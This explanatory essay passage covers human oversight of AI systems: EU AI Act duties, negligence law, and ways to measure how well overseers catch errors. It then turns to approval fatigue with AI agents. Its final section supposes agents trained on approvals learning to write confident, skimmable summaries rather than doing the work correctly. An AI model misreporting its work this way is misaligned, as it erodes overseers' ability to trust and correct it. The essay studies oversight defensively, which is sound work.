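- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
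- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system in a safe state

For the blood-pressure pump, the last requirement is the hardest to meet, because simply cutting off the drug could kill the patient. The requirement on automation bias is the weakest, because people can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Physicians trained to use AI still followed wrong advice in the trial Sánchez described.

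The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But they may organise their "own resources and activities", so the Act does not limit how many pumps one nurse may oversee. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

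These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need to comply were delayed. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For aircraft and machinery, the European Commission instead writes similar requirements into each sector's rules.

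The European Union also exempted systems already on the market by those dates, until their design changes significantly. One unit sold in time exempts later units of the same model. A private hospital could buy a new pump in 2031 that does not have to meet Article 14, if the manufacturer sold the first one before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

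Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act protects developers from liability if they follow a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one published by the US standards agency NIST. This protection depends on the process a company followed, whereas the EU's rule depends, at least on paper, on what the overseer is able to do.

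### Presence without capacity

Htin, an AI governance lawyer, argues that laws like the AI Act require an overseer to be present but do not ensure that the overseer can do the job. A regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform sets them up to fail. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this position a "warm body". After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

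Companies already seem to treat oversight as a formality. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how to provide a competent overseer or how to enforce the duty. She also cites a report that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it. If an overseer hands the check to another AI, that AI may repeat the first one's mistakes.

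Bauer (2026) defends the Act in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, pointing out that Article 14 does require capacity. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on a related rule, a high-risk system stays in that class if the person added to it cannot overturn its output. But Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators will struggle to verify capacity. They can see that a hospital assigned and trained a nurse, but they can tell little from that about whether she would catch an error. He cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

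Htin's criticism therefore applies more to how authorities are likely to enforce the Act than to its text. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, try to close the gap with a framework that 20 researchers developed from discussions at a 2025 seminar in Germany. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and an effective action must be available in time. If a pump's sensor has slipped and the nurse has no other reading, oversight fails for lack of the right information, however attentive the nurse is.

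The framework also divides oversight into three layers. A nurse corrects single doses in real time, engineers look for patterns across many patients, and a compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal duties. The researchers turned this into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The exercise shows that the template can reveal problems on paper, but it doesn't show whether hospitals using it have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to test whether oversight meets a legal requirement.

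Even a well-informed overseer with full authority may be exhausted or indifferent. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for an effective overseer, proposed by other researchers: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job well. The five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern power and knowledge. Fatigue and motivation depend largely on the employer, and the Act covers them only through the vague word "support".

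### Who pays when oversight fails?

If regulators cannot verify capacity in advance, courts can still make organisations pay afterwards. Htin proposes to do this through the law of negligence, under which people must compensate those they harm by failing to take reasonable care. American courts often judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A party is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

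B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. This is close to the inequality that tells a hospital whether a check is worth its cost, except that a court applies it after the accident.

Htin finds B hard to define for an overseer. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, doctors cannot verify its findings by eye, however hard they try. He would replace the vague duty to be vigilant with three duties that a court can check. Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train people for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised safety standard. If they could not, a court would presume them negligent after an unexplained accident. Deployers and developers would both have to continue to monitor the system and report failures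 to a shared database, which would help courts estimate P.

The proposal would move some of the blame from the nurse to the people who designed the nurse's job. But it relies heavily on documentation, and a developer can complete all of it and still ship a bad model. Htin would also treat a black box without aids such as saliency maps as a breach of duty in high-stakes settings, although studies of clinicians found that such maps had no clear effect on their decisions. A court could avoid this mistake by asking how much a precaution reduces harm, which would make the overseers' catch rate evidence in the case. If overseers catch 58% of errors, hiring them removes at most 58% of the expected harm (P × L).

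The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. According to Bauer, this directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. That should help a patient who sues the pump's manufacturer. It will help less if the pump worked as designed and the hospital had assigned too few nurses to watch it.

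Bauer himself suggests using contracts, in which a company that sells human backup for an AI could promise to pay its client whenever the backup fails. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be twice the loss to compensate the client on average. But courts in some countries refuse to enforce payments above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to allow them. The patient is also not a party to such a contract.

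### Turning duties into measurements

A hospital can test most of the abilities in Articles 14 and 26, though every measure can mislead if used alone.

| Duty | What to measure | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Share of out-of-domain cases the overseer recognises | The test cases may be more obvious than real ones |
| Resist automation bias | Catch rate on planted errors | An overseer who rejects everything scores 100% |
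| Interpret the output | Share of outputs the overseer explains correctly in a test | People may explain well in a test and skim at work |
| Override | Override rate, and how often overrides were right | A low rate can mean a good machine or an inattentive overseer |
| Stop the system safely | Time to reach a safe state in an unannounced drill | Drills usually happen on quiet days |
| Have enough support | Time per case, and workload in the busiest hour | Averages hide the peaks |
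| Stay competent | Accuracy without the machine | Easy practice cases flatter everyone |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to misread. If *p* is the machine's error rate, *q* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects, then

override rate = p × q + (1 − p) × f

Suppose no nurse rejects a correct infusion rate. On one ward, the pumps are wrong in 1% of decisions and nurses catch 80% of the errors. On another, the pumps are wrong in 2% and nurses catch 40%. Both wards have an override rate of 0.8%, but errors reach patients six times as often on the second.

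Time per case is more useful as a minimum than as a target. If reading a second instrument takes 20 seconds, a nurse who approves a rate after five seconds did not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the decision is more complicated. But experts may also get faster as they learn what to look at, so shorter reviews are a reason to test the catch rate, not proof of carelessness.

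Workload needs measuring at its peak. The share of an hour that checking takes up is

requests per hour × minutes per check / 60

If a nurse oversees 12 pumps that each send one request an hour, and each check takes two minutes, the nurse spends 24 minutes of every hour checking. If an emergency makes each pump send four requests in an hour, the nurse has 96 minutes of checking to do in that hour. The nurse's average workload for the month would barely change, although the requests sent during the emergency may be the ones that matter most.

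### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Real errors are usually too rare for a hospital to measure how often overseers catch them. The hospital can instead plant wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the system's real outputs without warning the overseer, and count how many the overseer rejects. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method for AI agents and call the planted errors canaries.

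To show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 90%, the hospital needs a test that an overseer with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. Someone who catches exactly 90% of errors catches *n* in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 29, where it is 4.7%, so 29 catches in 29 trials are enough. If one case in 200 contains a seeded error, the test takes 29 × 200 = 5,800 cases. The last column of the table assumes 50 checks per shift.

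| Catch rate to demonstrate | Seeded errors, all caught | Cases at one seed in 200 | Shifts for one nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 2,800 | 56 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 5,800 | 116 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 11,800 | 236 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 59,800 | 1,196 |

Even a nurse who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of passing the test by catching 29 in a row. Allowing one miss raises the number of seeded errors needed to 46 and the number of cases to 9,200. The test detects poor oversight much sooner. An overseer who catches 58%, as the physicians did at the end of the heart-sound trial, has a 96% chance of missing at least one of the first six seeded errors.

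Ten nurses could complete the 5,800 cases together in about 12 shifts, but the result would show the ward's average catch rate, not each nurse's. If nine nurses catch every error and one catches only a third, the average is still 93%. The hospital should also count how many of the other 5,771 outputs the nurses reject. If they wrongly reject 1%, they cause about 58 delays or wrong changes while catching 29 errors that were only planted for the test.

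Seeded errors must resemble real ones. If the hospital changes the proposed rate but leaves the pressure reading correct, it tests whether nurses notice an odd rate, not whether they notice a slipped sensor. If common-cause failures like the slipped sensor account for one real error in five, and nurses catch none of them, a 90% catch rate on seeded errors means a 72% catch rate on real ones. The result also applies only while the seeding continues. If the pump is really wrong once in 10,000 decisions, nurses see about 50 seeded errors for every real one, which probably keeps them more alert than they would be without seeding.

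Nurses will approve some of the seeded errors, and the software must stop those errors from reaching patients. With a 90% catch rate, a nurse approves a seeded error in one of every 2,000 cases and a real error in one of every 100,000. If the software failed to block 2% of the approved seeded errors, the test would double the number of wrong doses. The hospital should therefore try the test first on a simulator or on records of past patients, although nurses may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

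Managers can also misuse the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. A nurse who fears dismissal for missing a seed has a reason to learn what seeds look like. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives the nurse less reason to game the test.

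### Which designs could survive a budget cut?

A hospital that has to save money does the least damage by dropping its least useful checks first. It can send nurses only the cases where the pump's model is uncertain or a mistake would be severe. This kind of division saved time and improved accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Overseers may prefer it too. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

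Some participants preferred to grade borderline cases, but others picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, so the hospital should not leave the selection to the overseer. The larger danger is a model that is confidently wrong, because nobody sees those cases. Checking a random sample of the confident decisions helps a little. If nurses check 1% of 30,000 such decisions and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That would reveal a badly broken model but not one that is wrong once in 1,000. Managers may also be tempted to move the confidence threshold, because they can halve the number of cases sent to nurses by changing one setting, without dismissing anyone.

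A minimum staffing level makes such cuts more visible. Uber set one when it returned to two operators per test car, and an inspector can check it by counting. No trial has measured how much it improved safety, though, and a fixed number soon becomes unsuitable as a machine improves or a ward gets busier. A minimum standard of service would adapt better, such as requiring a nurse to reach 95% of alarms within one minute during the busiest hour. That standard fails if the hospital measures it on quiet days or counts nurses who are busy with other patients.

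Having enough overseers does not help if each must hurry. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets for overseers and choose overseers who do not benefit from approval. Neither group tested whether protected time helps overseers catch more errors. Keeping the "approve" button inactive for 20 seconds makes a nurse wait but does not ensure that the nurse checks the output. The hospital could make use of the wait by adding a question that requires a fresh reading from a second instrument.

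Breaks and rotation address fatigue. The best support for them is the half-hour limit on watching a nearly unchanging display. But a new overseer needs time to learn what has been happening. If that takes 15 minutes and each person watches for 30, the hospital needs a 15-minute overlap at every change, which adds 50% to staff time. Without the overlap, the person in charge would spend half of every shift catching up. Rotation between active tasks adds less staff time, because people who are busy with the process can usually stay alert for longer.

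Practice without the machine is meant to preserve skill. Htin argues for practising responses to failures in particular, citing the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover. One crash cannot show that drills would have saved the aircraft, and the colonoscopy trials have mixed results on whether doctors lose skill at all. US rail regulators nevertheless require training on the limits of automated train control, so that staff do not rely on it too much.

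Practice on real patients can do more harm than the skill is worth. If a nurse sets the wrong rate once in 100 decisions and the pump once in 10,000, doing 1% of decisions by hand nearly doubles total errors. Nurses can avoid these extra errors by practicing on a simulator, or by choosing a rate before seeing the pump's proposal and then investigating any large difference. The heart-sound trial found no sign that deciding first helps people catch errors, so the benefit of this second exercise would be practice, not immediate safety.

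Dettling and colleagues would change the overseer's job to directing small programs. This active role should help people stay skilled and attentive, and it is hard to cut because the system cannot run without them. But the method is untested, and Faas's workshops recorded what people wanted from an oversight job and did not measure how many errors they caught. An active role could also overload a dispatcher in an emergency. Someone who has chosen a strategy may be slow to see that it is failing, so a second person should still review the results.

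The remaining safeguard is to treat any cut in oversight as a safety change. A hospital that wants to move from 8 pumps per nurse to 12 would first need evidence that the change is safe, as it would if it replaced the pumps' software. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that this is possible, because it tested the removal of a second reader before hospitals adopted the change. For a smaller change, the hospital could run the seeded-error test on a few wards with 12 pumps per nurse and compare catch rates and response times with those on the other wards.

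This safeguard fails when nobody recognises the cut in oversight. Managers rarely announce that they are reducing oversight when they add four pumps to a ward, shorten a training course or move the nurses to another building. The hospital therefore needs a written list of numbers that nobody may change without a review, such as pumps per nurse, minutes per check and hours of practice. The AI Act does not fill this gap. A pump that was already on the market loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, but not if the hospital cuts the number of nurses.

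### When software agents keep asking for approval

AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without detailed instructions, make these problems worse because they work faster than people can read. An agent that maintains a hospital's software might search records, edit files and change settings hundreds of times in an afternoon. Developers often have the agent ask the user's permission before risky steps. In the terms used here, the user is then a gate for each of those steps.

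Mitchell and colleagues argue that in this arrangement "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who face one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. To judge a request properly, they would have to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it used. Experienced programmers instead take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, they also become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review.

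Their position paper reviews other research, and the evidence varies in quality. Some of it is programmers' own accounts, and one cited study measured brain activity in people writing essays, a task very different from supervising an agent. There is more support for the claim that repeated requests cause fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation and notes that it can develop unnoticed, long before a failure gets through.

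Requiring more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose a reviewer who sees every action is tired and stops 40% of the dangerous ones. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only the tenth of actions it rates riskiest, the reviewer might have time to stop 90% of the dangerous actions they see. They would then stop 60% of all dangerous actions if the filter finds two-thirds of them, but only 30% if it finds a third. In this example, asking less often is safer only if the filter finds more than about 44% of the dangerous actions.

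*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the model, oversight is safest when the reviewer gets fewer than the maximum number of requests. The model uses real data on how risky agents' actions are but simulates the reviewer's fatigue, so it cannot show how many requests a real person can handle. An organisation could measure this by planting dangerous requests early and late in a session and comparing the share caught.

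Making fewer requests also allows each one to be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which the agent may act freely, having software check whatever does not need judgement, and grouping related changes for the user to review together. The hospital's agent could read manuals and work on a copy of the pump software without asking. It would need approval before changing anything on a working pump, and the engineer would then see the complete change, the test results and the worst plausible consequence. The batches have to be small enough to read, because a very long list of changes would bring the fatigue back.

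Some argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. Better explanations may not solve the problem, because tired people may not read them. Others argue that well-aligned agents will not need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. This last argument will gain force if agents become more reliable, but an organisation would still need better evidence of that reliability than approvals from tired reviewers.

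Such approvals can also make the agents worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they count every approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries over agents that do the work correctly. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured it. They recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, and auditing approvals before anyone uses them for training. In the hospital, the audit would discard approvals from an engineer who had just let several planted errors through.
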